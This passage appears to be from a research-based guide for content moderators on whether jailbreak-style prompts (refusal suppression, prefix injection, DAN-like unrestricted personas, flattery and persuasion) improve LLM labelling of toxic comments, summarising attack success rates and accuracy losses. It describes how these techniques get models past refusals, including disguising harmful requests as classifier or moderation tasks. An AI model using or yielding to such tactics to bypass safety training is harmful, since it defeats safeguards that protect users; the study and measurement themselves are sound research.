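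The February 2025 version was narrower because it banned transforming sexual content involving minors, but according to thezvi's summary, it still allowed models to transform dangerous information and sensitive personal data. None of Chu and colleagues' texts fell under that ban, so GPT-5.2's higher rate of harmful responses may partly reflect what OpenAI wanted its models to do, rather than a failure of safety training.

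The rules have changed since then. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses a chain of command to handle conflicts between being helpful and preventing serious harm. That December, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17. A moderator who wants to rely on an exception for supplied text should check the current edition.

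In thezvi's summary of OpenAI's chain of command, platform rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. A developer or user therefore can't override a platform rule by telling the model never to refuse. If no platform rule forbids labelling a comment, a model that followed the rules perfectly wouldn't need to be told not to refuse.

OpenAI also publishes gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of open models it recommends for classifying content against a policy the user provides. Releasing such models would make little sense if labelling harmful text were objectionable in itself.

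*SpecEval* (2025) describes Anthropic as training Claude against a "constitution" of behavioural principles, focused on being helpful, honest and harmless. These aims are compatible in most labelling, since an accurate label helps the moderator and harms nobody. They can conflict when the user wants a translation of extremist material, and then the model has to weigh them against each other.

Developers' written rules are an imperfect guide to what their models will do. *SpecEval* reports significant gaps between the two. Asking the model isn't reliable either. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) prompted four models to describe their safety policies for 45 categories of harm, then tested whether they followed them. Llama 3.3's stated policy was to refuse without exception in 36 categories, but its average consistency with its stated rules was only about 25%. OpenAI's o4-mini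 reached 80%, but its answers for 13 categories contained no rule clear enough to test. The four models' stated rules were all of the same type in only five categories. These scores are somewhat uncertain because DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the four models, also sorted the rules into types. Even so, a moderator will learn more by sending a model a few dozen real comments than by asking whether it would label them.

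### Rules against circumventing safeguards

Usage policies apply to customers rather than models, so a customer's prompt can breach their contract even when the developer's rules for the model allow the task. Whether refusal suppression does so depends largely on how the developer words any clause about circumvention. A ban on bypassing safeguards for any purpose would cover it even in a labelling project, but a ban on bypassing them to obtain harmful output arguably would not, since the output is only a label. An exemption for approved safety research might protect a university group but not a company that moderates its own forum.

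Technical definitions are also open to argument. Microsoft defines a user prompt attack as a prompt designed to make a model do things it was trained to avoid, or to break the rules in the system message. A moderator could reply that nobody meant to train the model to avoid labelling insults. That might persuade a person reviewing the account, but an automatic filter classifies the prompt without that explanation. Moderators planning to use such prompts at scale should first get the vendor's written permission, especially if losing the account would stop their moderation.

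## Which prompts are used to prevent refusals, and how well do they work?

Most prompts that people write to prevent refusals combine a few simple patterns:

| Pattern | What the prompt does |
|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | Forbids apologies, disclaimers or the words typical of refusals |
| Prefix injection | Makes the model start its answer with words that a refusal would rarely follow |
| Unrestricted character | Gives the model a persona with no rules or ethics |
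| Flattery | Praises the model before making the request |
| Other persuasion | Cites an expert, claims urgency, starts with a smaller request, and so on |

*Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (2025), a survey of attacks on language models, treats role-play as a form of refusal suppression because a character's rules can exclude the usual ways of refusing.

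Researchers usually measure how well these patterns work by *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which a jailbreak gets a response that counts as harmful compliance. None of the experiments below tested whether a model labelled comments correctly, so a prompt with a high success rate could still produce poor moderation labels.

### Refusal suppression

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) introduced refusal suppression as a type of attack in *Jailbroken*. Their prompt included a short list of rules that banned apologies, disclaimers and common refusal words. They tested it and 29 other methods on three models, using 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. They read every answer and counted those that were harmful and on topic, but did not score the answers for accuracy.

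| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Refusal suppression with the rules inverted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| AIM (unrestricted character) | 75% | 0% | 97% |
| Developer Mode v2 (unrestricted character) | 53% | 0% | 78% |
| Evil Confidant (unrestricted character) | 0% | 0% | 66% |

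Refusal suppression clearly increased GPT-4's harmful answers, from one to eight out of 32 requests, but GPT-4 still refused 72% of the time. The sample is too small to rank the models, because eight out of 32 is compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 42%. That range includes the results for both Claude and GPT-3.5.

The inverted rules, used as a control, kept the format of the original list but encouraged the model to apologise and add disclaimers. With these rules, no model gave a harmful answer, so the jailbreak depends on the content of the rules and not just their format. Wei and colleagues explain this as a conflict between a model's training to follow instructions and its safety training.

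The inverted rules are not a neutral control, because they invite refusals. Comparing refusal suppression with the request alone gives a better estimate of the effect. The control also can't show which rule caused the effect. Most of it might come from banning apologies, or from banning certain words.

A ban on refusal words can also change how a model refuses without making it comply. In one example, GPT-4 was asked to name its favourite adult websites under such a ban. It replied that it had no personal preferences and offered to help with something else, without apologising or using any of the banned words. A search for stock refusal phrases would miss this refusal, so the prompt would seem to have worked.

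### Combinations, and moderation as a disguise

The most successful attacks in the experiment mostly combined several techniques. When Wei and colleagues added prefix injection and an encoded version of the request to refusal suppression, success rose to 56% on GPT-4 and 66% on Claude. Adding more constraints on style and format raised it to 94% on GPT-4. The same combinations succeeded at most 3% of the time on GPT-3.5, because that model couldn't reliably read the encoded text. Someone who copies a long prompt from the internet therefore can't tell how much of its success comes from the ban on refusing.

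Two other attacks were disguised as moderation tasks. One had the model continue a set of inappropriate requests and responses, supposedly for training a classifier. This worked on 53% of the requests with GPT-4, 6% with GPT-3.5 and none with Claude.

The other attack began by having GPT-4 label the sensitive words in a harmful request, as if for a content filter. The attack then disguised those words and sent the request, succeeding 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 59% on Claude. So labels can occasionally help an attacker, although this attacker could have found the sensitive words by reading the request.

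### Unrestricted characters

The best-known unrestricted character is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which Wei and colleagues trace to a Reddit post from 2022. Users told ChatGPT to play a character that wasn't bound by OpenAI's rules, and to return to the role whenever it slipped. Some versions tried to suppress refusals by giving the character points and taking some away each time it refused.

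The three characters in the table are similar to DAN, and their results depended heavily on the model. Evil Confidant worked on 66% of the requests with GPT-3.5 but none with GPT-4. When Wei and colleagues moved the same character into GPT-4's system prompt, it worked on 53%. A character's results in a user message may therefore be a poor guide to its results in a system prompt, where a developer would normally put it.

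Claude v1.3 resisted all three role-play prompts, and Wei and colleagues found evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. A fourth, a variant of Developer Mode, worked on 9% of the requests. Under AIM and Evil Confidant, Claude even refused a harmless question whose answer was "unicorn". A moderator who used either character to get labels from Claude might therefore have caused refusals that a plain question would have avoided.

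### How DAN spread and stopped working

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They grouped prompts with similar wording into 131 families, most of them small. The family containing the original DAN was the earliest and most widespread. It first appeared in their data on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums about a month later. It stopped spreading after October, possibly because vendors had patched their models against it.

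Later families added fictional worlds, a fake developer mode, or a second character who contradicted the first one's answers. Most people sharing these prompts seem to have been amateurs, since 79% of the 803 accounts did so only once. The prompts were hard to tell apart from ordinary role-playing games, which users set up in much the same way.

To see how well the prompts worked, Shen and colleagues took five from each of the 11 largest families and combined them with 390 questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They repeated each combination five times. These are some of the results for GPT-3.5:

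| Topic | Success without a jailbreak | Average success with one |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% |
| Hate speech | 13.3% | 58.7% |
| Legal opinion | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% |
| All 13 topics | 41.0% | 68.5% |

The jailbreaks greatly reduced refusals on questions GPT-3.5 usually refused, but had no effect or increased refusals on questions it usually answered. Some of the new refusals came from the persona. One prompt gave GPT-3.5 a persona with a sexual purpose, and the model then declined to write campaign emails because that wasn't the persona's job. Current commercial models seem to refuse few ordinary comments, so labelling them is probably more like the lobbying questions than the illegal ones. If so, an unrestricted persona would help little and could make things worse.

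The gains also differed greatly between models. Over all topics, the same prompts raised the success rate from 44.2% to 68.5% on GPT-4, but only from 52.8% to 55.5% on Google's PaLM 2.

OpenAI's updates made jailbreak prompts much less effective within a year. Their average success on GPT-3.5 was 68.5% for the March 2023 version, 67.1% for June and 10.3% for November. The November version answered 41.6% of the questions without a jailbreak, so adding one now made an answer much less likely. That version refused to add one and one when the question came with a known jailbreak. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts. Small changes in wording partly restored the prompts' success, which suggests that this safeguard relied on recognising familiar text.

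### Tactics in ordinary chats

People who post jailbreaks online aren't typical users, so *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) looked at two large collections of real chatbot conversations whose users hadn't been asked to jailbreak the chatbots. The researchers selected the single-turn conversations that OpenAI's Moderation API had flagged. They sent the prompts from these conversations to a model with light safety training and kept the roughly 16,850 that produced a harmful answer.

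The researchers read around 200 of these and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then searched the rest for these and new tactics. It found about 105,000 uses, which the researchers grouped into around 5,700 distinct tactics. The ones they considered new included putting a content warning before the harmful request, blaming the model in advance for not complying, and presenting harm as humour.

The ordinary users' prompts contained about six tactics on average, close to the six to seven in each DAN-style prompt collected online. Experiments that test one pattern at a time therefore differ from how people actually write jailbreaks, and it would be hard to tell which part of a real prompt made it effective.

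The catalogue's size needs careful interpretation. It has 11 times as many distinct tactics as the researchers found in a collection of DAN-style prompts, but it comes from 25 times as many prompts. GPT-4 also identified most of the tactics, and the number of distinct tactics depends on how similar two descriptions must be to count as the same one.

A tactic's presence in the catalogue also doesn't show that it works on a well-defended model, since the researchers selected the prompts using a weakly defended one. They tested combinations of tactics by having another language model use them to rewrite harmful requests. The combinations eventually succeeded on 79.9% of 159 requests to GPT-4, but took 8.6 attempts on average, so a moderator who sends each comment once shouldn't expect similar results.

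### Flattery and other persuasion

Persuasive prompts give a model reasons or social pressure to comply, rather than new rules or a new identity. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built a taxonomy of persuasion techniques and a tool that uses it to rewrite harmful requests automatically. They published the taxonomy but restricted access to the jailbreak data. According to *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), the taxonomy has 40 techniques in 13 strategies. It groups praise with emotional appeals and references to past cooperation, and places urgency and appeals to authority in other groups.

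The effect of praise is only clear when it is tested separately, as Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) did with GPT-4o mini in *Call Me A Jerk*. They tested seven principles of persuasion from social psychology, one of which, "liking", took the form of a compliment. They asked the model to either insult the user or explain how to synthesise lidocaine, a local anaesthetic.

For each combination of request and principle, the researchers wrote one prompt that used the principle and a matched control that didn't. They ran each prompt 1,000 times, and another language model scored the resulting 28,000 conversations for compliance. Using a principle raised the overall compliance rate from 33.3% to 72.0%.

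Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, then ran a larger experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which generate reasoning before they answer. Across 126,000 conversations with requests about six regulated substances, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%.

In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the control and the second is for the persuasive prompt.

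| Principle | Insult, 2025 | Lidocaine, 2025 | Regulated substances, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking (praise) | 28.3% → 49.6% | 99.9% → 99.6% | 19% → 26% |
| Authority | 31.9% → 72.4% | 4.7% → 95.2% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment (a smaller request first) | 18.8% → 100% | 0.7% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Reciprocity (a favour first) | 12.2% → 22.5% | 85.4% → 92.3% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity (limited time) | 13.2% → 85.1% | 47.9% → 77.0% | 54% → 63% |
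| Social proof (others do it) | 90.4% → 95.8% | 1.0% → 17.5% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity (shared identity) | 2.1% → 46.5% | 29.6% → 54.2% | 23% → 45% |

In the 2025 study, compliments produced about 4% of the total increase across the seven principles, compared with 14% if each had contributed equally. In the 2026 study, they produced about 6%. Starting with a smaller request produced a third of the increase in both studies.

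The 2025 figure may understate the effect of praise. The control prompt praised humans instead of the model, and with it the model already explained how to make lidocaine almost every time, which left little room for an increase. When the request was for an insult, praising the model raised compliance by 21 points. Since both prompts contained praise, the increase came from flattering the model rather than from a friendly tone in general.

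Compliance with the lidocaine request ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% across the controls, even though none of them contained deliberate persuasion. The wording around a request can therefore matter as much as any of the principles. This is one reason not to read the table as a ranking of persuasion techniques, and Meincke and colleagues warn against doing so.

The effect of persuasion also varied with the request and the model. Adding three more insults and two more drugs to the 2025 study reduced the average increase in compliance from 39 points to 28. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion raised compliance in only about half of the conversations. In the rest, compliance was already near its maximum or stayed near zero.

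### Which results still apply

The success rates above for refusal suppression and unrestricted characters come from 2023 models. Such figures can go out of date quickly, as the collapse of DAN-style prompts between June and November of that year shows. They are still good evidence that instructions about refusing can change whether a model refuses, but a moderator can't use them to predict how a ban on apologies would affect a model in 2026.

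Meincke and colleagues now call their 2025 study of persuasion preliminary and refer readers to the 2026 one. In the new study, all seven persuasion principles raised compliance on all three models, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. The average increase was 16 points, compared with 39 in the earlier study. Meincke and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the models' reasoning and partly to the earlier study's easier request for an insult. In the praise condition, a model's reasoning sometimes included a statement that the user was trying to flatter it.

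Even 16 points is probably a larger effect than persuasion would have on a typical request. The researchers used a pilot to choose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. That is a sensible way to detect an effect, but it excludes requests where persuasion would change little. The result also can't be extended to refusal suppression or unrestricted characters, because a vendor may have trained a model to resist well-known jailbreaks without making it less responsive to compliments.

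Current models differ greatly in how often they comply with harmful requests, even without a jailbreak. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues asked models to persuade users of harmful positions, such as support for radicalisation. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied, whereas Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. A jailbreak tested on these requests with only Gemini 3 Pro would look very effective even though it barely raised compliance.

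Moderators can easily credit a ban on refusals for labels the model would have given anyway. If a moderator adds the ban and the model labels 98% of the comments, it might have labelled 98% without the ban. The moderator needs to send the same comments without it to find out. If the plain prompt already gets labels for 98%, any other prompt could add at most two percentage points.

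## What happens to the labels when refusals are forbidden?

A prompt can stop a model from refusing and still make its labels worse.

Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, measured how jailbreaks affect labels. They had noticed that people who label sensitive text with language models often add a jailbreak as a routine step.

### Four jailbreaks on eleven labelling tasks

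Salinas and Morstatter took 1,000 items from each of 11 datasets with known answers. One of these, Jigsaw Toxicity, consists of public comments, each of which at least 100 people had judged toxic or non-toxic. The other ten cover grammar, humour, sarcasm, film reviews, the stance of tweets, cause and effect, logical inference, two kinds of reading comprehension, and school maths.

The experiments used ChatGPT (the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5) and three sizes of Llama 2. The plain prompt contained the question and a request for the answer as a Python list, which a program can easily read. Other versions added refusal suppression or role-play as one of three unrestricted characters. The models always output the most likely next word, so differences between prompts should not come from random sampling.

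This table shows accuracy over all 11,000 items, with an invalid response counted as wrong:

| Prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 41.8% | 57.7% | 65.0% | 78.6% |
| Refusal suppression | 42.6% | 55.0% | 56.5% | 67.1% |
| Evil Confidant | 29.0% | 20.5% | 18.0% | 60.4% |
| AIM | 19.3% | 30.1% | 55.0% | 6.3% |
| Developer Mode v2 | 26.4% | 46.3% | 45.0% | 4.1% |

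The only improvement was 0.8 points, from refusal suppression on the smallest model. Refusal suppression lowered scores by 11.5 points on ChatGPT and 8.5 points on Llama 2 70B, although the paper's text describes the loss as "over 9%" for both models.

The AIM and Developer Mode jailbreaks ruined ChatGPT's results because it answered around 90% of those prompts with a stock apology, even when the question was about grammar. Salinas and Morstatter suspect that OpenAI had trained it to reject these particular jailbreaks, which fits Shen and colleagues' finding that known jailbreaks had mostly stopped working on the November version.

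Larger Llama models gave fewer invalid responses than smaller ones to AIM and Developer Mode, but more to Evil Confidant and refusal suppression. A moderator who tested a ban on refusals on a small Llama model would therefore have learned little about how a larger one would react.

### Missing labels and wrong labels

Accuracy can fall because the model gives fewer labels or because it gives worse ones. The two are related by

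overall accuracy = share answered × accuracy on answered items.

Refusal suppression lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 11.5 points from the plain prompt, to 67.1%, mostly because ChatGPT gave more wrong labels. Fewer than 3% of its responses were invalid, so even if it would otherwise have labelled all of those items correctly, they explain less than 3 points of the drop. Its accuracy on the items it answered was at most about 69%. Evil Confidant also lowered accuracy mostly through wrong labels. Fewer than 3% of responses with that prompt were invalid, and accuracy on the answered items was at most 62%.

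The calculation doesn't work for AIM. If exactly 90% of responses were invalid, accuracy on the rest would be 63%. But "around 90%" is a rough figure, and small changes in it make a large difference:

| Share of invalid responses | AIM, accuracy on answered items | Developer Mode v2, accuracy on answered items |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 53% | 34% |
| 90% | 63% | 41% |
| 92% | 79% | 51% |

So when ChatGPT did answer under AIM, it could have been just as accurate as with the plain prompt, or far less accurate. The items it answered were also unrepresentative. Nearly half of AIM's correct answers came from one reading comprehension test, and almost none came from the sarcasm or tweet tasks.

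The wrong labels under refusal suppression were unevenly spread as well. These are ChatGPT's results by task:

| Task | Possible answers | Plain | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | A number | 80% | 27% |
| Humour | Funny, not funny | 81% | 62% |
| Sarcasm | Sarcastic, not sarcastic | 63% | 48% |
| True-or-false reading questions | True, false | 78% | 69% |
| Stance of tweets | In favour, against | 78% | 69% |
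| Toxicity | Toxic, non-toxic | 91% | 85% |
| Multiple-choice reading questions | A, B, C, D | 82% | 76% |
| Cause and effect | Alternative 1, alternative 2 | 92% | 87% |
| Film reviews | Positive, negative | 92% | 88% |
| Logical inference | Entailment, contradiction, neutral | 47% | 45% |
| Grammar | Acceptable, unacceptable | 83% | 82% |

Maths accounts for about two fifths of the total loss, and without it the average fall is 7.6 points. The maths prompt asked ChatGPT to write out its reasoning, and the refusal-suppression rules probably made that harder by banning several everyday words. ChatGPT's maths accuracy also fell to 20% when Salinas and Morstatter switched on an API setting that forces answers into JSON, a strict data format, perhaps because this too interfered with the reasoning. This part of the loss might affect a moderator who needs only a one-word label less than one who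 asks the model to explain its decision first.

### Toxic comments

Jigsaw Toxicity is the only one of the 11 tasks that closely resembles moderation. ChatGPT labeled 91% of the comments correctly with the plain prompt, so refusals could have affected at most 9%.

| Prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 67% | 66% | 77% | 91% |
| Refusal suppression | 49% | 64% | 65% | 85% |
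| Evil Confidant | 51% | 45% | 34% | 69% |
| AIM | 26% | 35% | 59% | 3% |
| Developer Mode v2 | 34% | 74% | 46% | 13% |

Refusal suppression changed 111 of ChatGPT's 1,000 toxicity labels and lowered accuracy by six points. Since there are only two possible labels, this means roughly 85 correct labels became wrong and 25 wrong ones became correct (ignoring the few invalid responses). Thanking the model at the end of the prompt changed 26 labels.

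This loss depended on the format of the answer, which mattered at least as much for toxicity as the ban on refusing. When Salinas and Morstatter repeated the ChatGPT tests without asking for a list, toxicity accuracy was 82% with the plain prompt and 83% with refusal suppression. These two scores don't show that the ban is harmless, because accuracy without a set format was very sensitive to wording, rising to 91% when they phrased the question as an instruction and falling to 78% when they added a thank-you. Over all 11 tasks, refusal suppression still reduced accuracy from 80% to 68%.

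One rule in the refusal-suppression prompt forbade negative sentences about the subject. Calling a comment toxic arguably breaks that rule, so the rule might have pushed ChatGPT towards answering "non-toxic". The published results give accuracy and the number of changed labels, but not how many comments ChatGPT called toxic under each prompt, so they allow only an indirect test of this possibility.

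If the rule worked that way, accuracy should have fallen most on tasks where one answer is clearly a criticism. Instead, it fell by an average of 3.7 points for toxicity, grammar and film reviews, and by 5.5 points for the four reading, cause-and-effect and inference tasks, whose labels are neutral. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because a shift towards "non-toxic" would improve the accuracy of a model that had been flagging too much. Anyone who has run both prompts on the same comments can check this for their own data by counting the "toxic" labels in each set.

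Evil Confidant pushed labels the other way. Without a set format, ChatGPT in this role called more than 99% of the comments toxic, but its accuracy was 58%. Labeling every comment toxic would have been about as accurate, which suggests that roughly 58% of the sample was toxic. On the grammar task, ChatGPT in the same role called every sentence unacceptable and scored 29%. A moderator who checked only whether the model returned labels would have missed these errors.

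### Which comments changed label

Salinas and Morstatter tested whether changing the prompt mostly affects borderline comments. They used entropy to measure how much human annotators had disagreed about each Jigsaw comment and how much each model's labels for it varied across prompts, then correlated the two. With two labels, entropy is 1 bit for an even split and about 0.29 bits for a 95-to-5 split.

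When the prompt's wording changed slightly, ChatGPT's labels tended to vary more on comments that people disagreed about, roughly as expected, though the correlation was weak (0.12). Across the jailbreaks, the correlation was negative on all four models, from −0.35 to −0.40, meaning that labels tended to vary more on comments that people agreed about.

Refusals could explain this, because obvious cases will look unstable if a model refuses the most blatant comments under one jailbreak and labels them under another. The pattern could also arise if Evil Confidant led the model to label plainly harmless comments toxic when the other prompts did not. Salinas and Morstatter tested neither explanation, and a correlation of −0.4 accounts for only about 16% of the variation. Still, a moderator who adds a jailbreak and rechecks only the borderline comments could miss many of the labels it changed.

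### Do tips help?

The same experiment tested the popular belief that models give better answers when the user promises a tip. The tips ranged from $1 to $1,000, and one version told the model it would get no tip.

| Added to the plain prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.8% | 57.7% | 65.0% | 78.6% |
| No tip | 35.3% | 55.2% | 63.1% | 78.0% |
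| $1 | 52.0% | 57.9% | 62.1% | 78.2% |
| $10 | 52.6% | 56.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% |
| $100 | 50.6% | 54.0% | 59.0% | 78.2% |
| $1,000 | 47.8% | 52.0% | 56.9% | 78.1% |

If tips worked as incentives, larger ones should help more and refusing to tip should do worst. Only Llama 2 7B came close to this pattern, and even there $1,000 did worse than $1. Llama 2 70B was most accurate when the prompt didn't mention money, and refusing to tip lowered its accuracy less than any offer did.

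On the toxicity task without a set format, promising ChatGPT a tip raised its accuracy from 82% to 90% or 91%. Telling it that it would get no tip raised accuracy to 89%, so most of the gain did not come from the promise of a reward.

Later tests in *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) also found no reliable rule for polite wording. Politeness sometimes raised a model's accuracy on a question and sometimes lowered it, and it was hard to predict which.

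### When the plain prompt mostly fails

Most of Salinas and Morstatter's tasks were innocuous, so there were few refusals for a jailbreak to remove. Their study therefore measures the drawbacks of these prompts but provides very little evidence of their benefits.

Refusal suppression is worthwhile only if the plain prompt refuses often enough. Suppose that a plain prompt correctly labels 91% of the comments it answers, a rough reading of the ChatGPT toxicity results, and that refusal suppression removes every refusal but lowers accuracy to 85%. The two prompts then give the same number of correct labels if the plain prompt refuses about 7% of comments. With fewer refusals than that, the plain prompt gives more. The true threshold is probably higher, because a moderator can see a refusal and pass the comment to a person, whereas a wrong label looks the same as a correct one.

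Prome, Tamiti and Barua (2025), in *Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection*, studied a case in which the model refused nearly everything. They first fine-tuned the model, Llama 2 7B, on a small set of labelled comments. They then compared plain, refusal-suppressing, flattering and role-play prompts on 500 comments each in Bengali, English, German and Hindi, after translating the non-English comments with Google Translate.

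The score for each prompt is weighted F1, which combines precision and recall into one number for each label, then averages the two labels' numbers, weighting each by how many comments truly belong to that label. A perfect score is 100. The last column is the simple average of the scores for the four languages.

| Prompt | Bengali | English | German | Hindi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 33.9 | 38.3 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 35.0 |
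| Plain, with both labels defined | 43.7 | 51.3 | 46.1 | 45.0 | 46.5 |
| Refusal suppression | 51.8 | 55.1 | 44.8 | 41.1 | 48.2 |
| Flattery | 81.0 | 75.2 | 74.0 | 66.8 | 74.2 |
| Role-play: office employee | 48.7 | 56.3 | 47.9 | 47.0 | 50.0 |
| Role-play: misogynist | 92.4 | 79.9 | 79.8 | 75.4 | 81.9 |
| Guideline with several examples | 85.4 | 80.3 | 88.0 | 85.5 | 84.8 |
| Neutral words in place of "hate" | 93.2 | 77.7 | 80.8 | 87.2 | 84.7 |

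Refusal suppression raised the average by 13 points, but the model still refused most of the comments. Defining the two labels, without forbidding anything, worked almost as well overall and slightly better in German and Hindi. Flattery did much better than either, although the model still often refused. This improvement is surprising because compliments achieved little in the persuasion experiments on GPT-4o mini.

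The program that read the answers took the first label-like keyword it found, so it could have recorded a refusal that mentioned hate speech as the label "hate speech". This seems to have happened with the plain prompt, which had a weighted F1 between 33 and 35 in three of the four languages. Calling every comment hate speech on an evenly split sample gives 33.3. The table may therefore mostly show how often each prompt got past a refusal, and it can't show whether flattery or role-play made the model's genuine labels better or worse.

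This would also explain why the two studies got different results. In Salinas and Morstatter's test, the plain prompt already produced many correct labels, and refusal suppression lowered the small Llama model's accuracy at classifying toxicity from 67% to 49%. In Prome and colleagues' test of the same model, the plain prompt produced almost no correct labels, so accuracy could hardly fall.

The role-play scores varied widely between characters. Prome and colleagues think that the misogynist did well because the role was relevant to the comments, many of which attacked women. But the role prompts also differed in their wording, and some included a whole story. One prompt about a threatened astronaut scored 82 in Hindi and 44 in German. Promised tips and threatened fines, some of them in the billions of dollars, again made no consistent difference.

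Prome and colleagues' preferred method avoids the word "hate" because they had noticed that the model refused more often the more the prompt used it. They told the model to sort comments into two neutral categories, such as "rose" and "thorn", and explained what belonged in each. The same approach with ordinary labels averaged 69, so the neutral words added about 16 points. That estimate is probably too high, since it uses whichever of four word pairs had the best average. In English, the pairs scored from 64 to 78.

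A written guideline with several examples did as well as the best word pair while using the term "hate speech". The prompt did put some pressure on the model to answer, by telling it that it had to choose one of the two labels.

### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave a name to the accuracy a model loses when a jailbreak gets it to answer. They define it as

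jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy on answered items) / baseline accuracy.

The baseline for the jailbreak tax is the model's accuracy when it has no reason to refuse. Refusals don't count towards the tax, so a jailbreak that rarely works can still have a tax of zero. With the plain prompt as the baseline, ChatGPT's results in Salinas and Morstatter's study imply a tax of about 12% to 15% for refusal suppression and 21% to 23% for Evil Confidant.

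It is hard to check whether a model's instructions for making weapons are correct, so Nikolić and colleagues used maths and biology questions and found ways to make models refuse them. For some models, they wrote a system prompt that banned the topic or fine-tuned the model to decline it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing safety training. They had GPT-4o rewrite school maths problems so that the characters counted bombs or sold drugs, while keeping the numbers the same. If Claude still answered a problem, they had it rewritten again with a new topic. Claude refused 93% of the resulting problems.

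Those refusals resemble the ones moderators encounter, because the task is harmless and only the vocabulary is alarming. Nikolić and colleagues also wrote baseline versions about unicorns and magic potions, to check whether the strange wording alone confused the model. Several jailbreaks got Claude to answer the bomb problems, two of them more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

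The jailbreak tax on the Llama 3.1 models ranged from almost nothing to 92%. It was highest on maths for an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target answers. Jailbreaks with similar success rates often had very different taxes. The tax wasn't consistently lower for larger Llama models or higher for harder maths problems.

The simplest of the eight jailbreaks also reduced accuracy the least. It told the model to answer questions on a topic that the system prompt had banned, and accuracy did not drop. This attack is the closest of the eight to refusal suppression, although it only had to override another instruction rather than safety training. The result suggests that permission to answer does little harm by itself, so the losses in Salinas and Morstatter's study may have come from the rest of the prompt, such as the banned words.

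Earlier work had suggested the same. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) covers 37 jailbreaks and scores the responses on both willingness and quality, because previous automatic scoring had mostly rewarded models for not refusing. In the paper's tests, applying jailbreaks to ordinary questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, lowered performance.

### Newer models

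Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) have since measured how much accuracy more recent models lose when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, they tested 28 jailbreaks on five models, using five sets of harmless biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its baseline accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it had the most time to reason.

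Even the 33% loss overstates what a moderator would be likely to see, because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks disguised the question with a code, which weaker models had trouble reading. Role-play and similar prompts without a code mostly reduced performance by less than 10% on every model above Haiku. Longer jailbreaks reduced performance more, with or without a code, and the losses were larger on questions that needed reasoning than on those that needed only recall. A short addition to a simple labelling prompt should therefore cause a relatively small loss.

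Nikolić and colleagues found no benefit from larger models, whereas Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found a clear benefit from more capable ones. The difference may be due to the attacks each group used. Some of the attacks Nikolić and colleagues tested let another model rewrite the prompt, which can garble the question in ways that even a strong model can't repair. Zhu and colleagues inserted the question into a fixed template, so a model that could read the template or decode the text still had the original question.

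The Anthropic figures also show the jailbreaks at their best, because Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking the question for each jailbreak and kept the best score. That suits an estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve, but a moderator who uses one prompt for every comment would probably lose more performance. None of the 28 jailbreaks was a plain ban on refusing, and none of the tasks involved judging whether a comment was abusive, so refusal suppression could still reduce a current model's performance, though perhaps by less than it reduced ChatGPT's in 2023.

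A moderator can measure how forbidding refusals affects accuracy by testing the plain prompt and the jailbreak on a few hundred comments that people have already labelled. The moderator can then compare the two prompts on the comments that the plain prompt labels, because the jailbreak has no refusals to remove there and any fall in accuracy has no offsetting benefit.

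## How do personas and social pressure change moderation decisions?

Moderation prompts can use three kinds of role or persona. A *professional role*, such as content moderator, mostly describes the job the model should do. With a *demographic or political persona*, the model answers as, for example, a Muslim or a conservative, which changes whose judgement the label should reflect. A *claimed role* is one that users give themselves, such as forum moderator, and the model usually can't check it.

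Personas and social pressure can change whether the model answers and which label it gives, even without the instruction to ignore its rules that comes with an unrestricted character.

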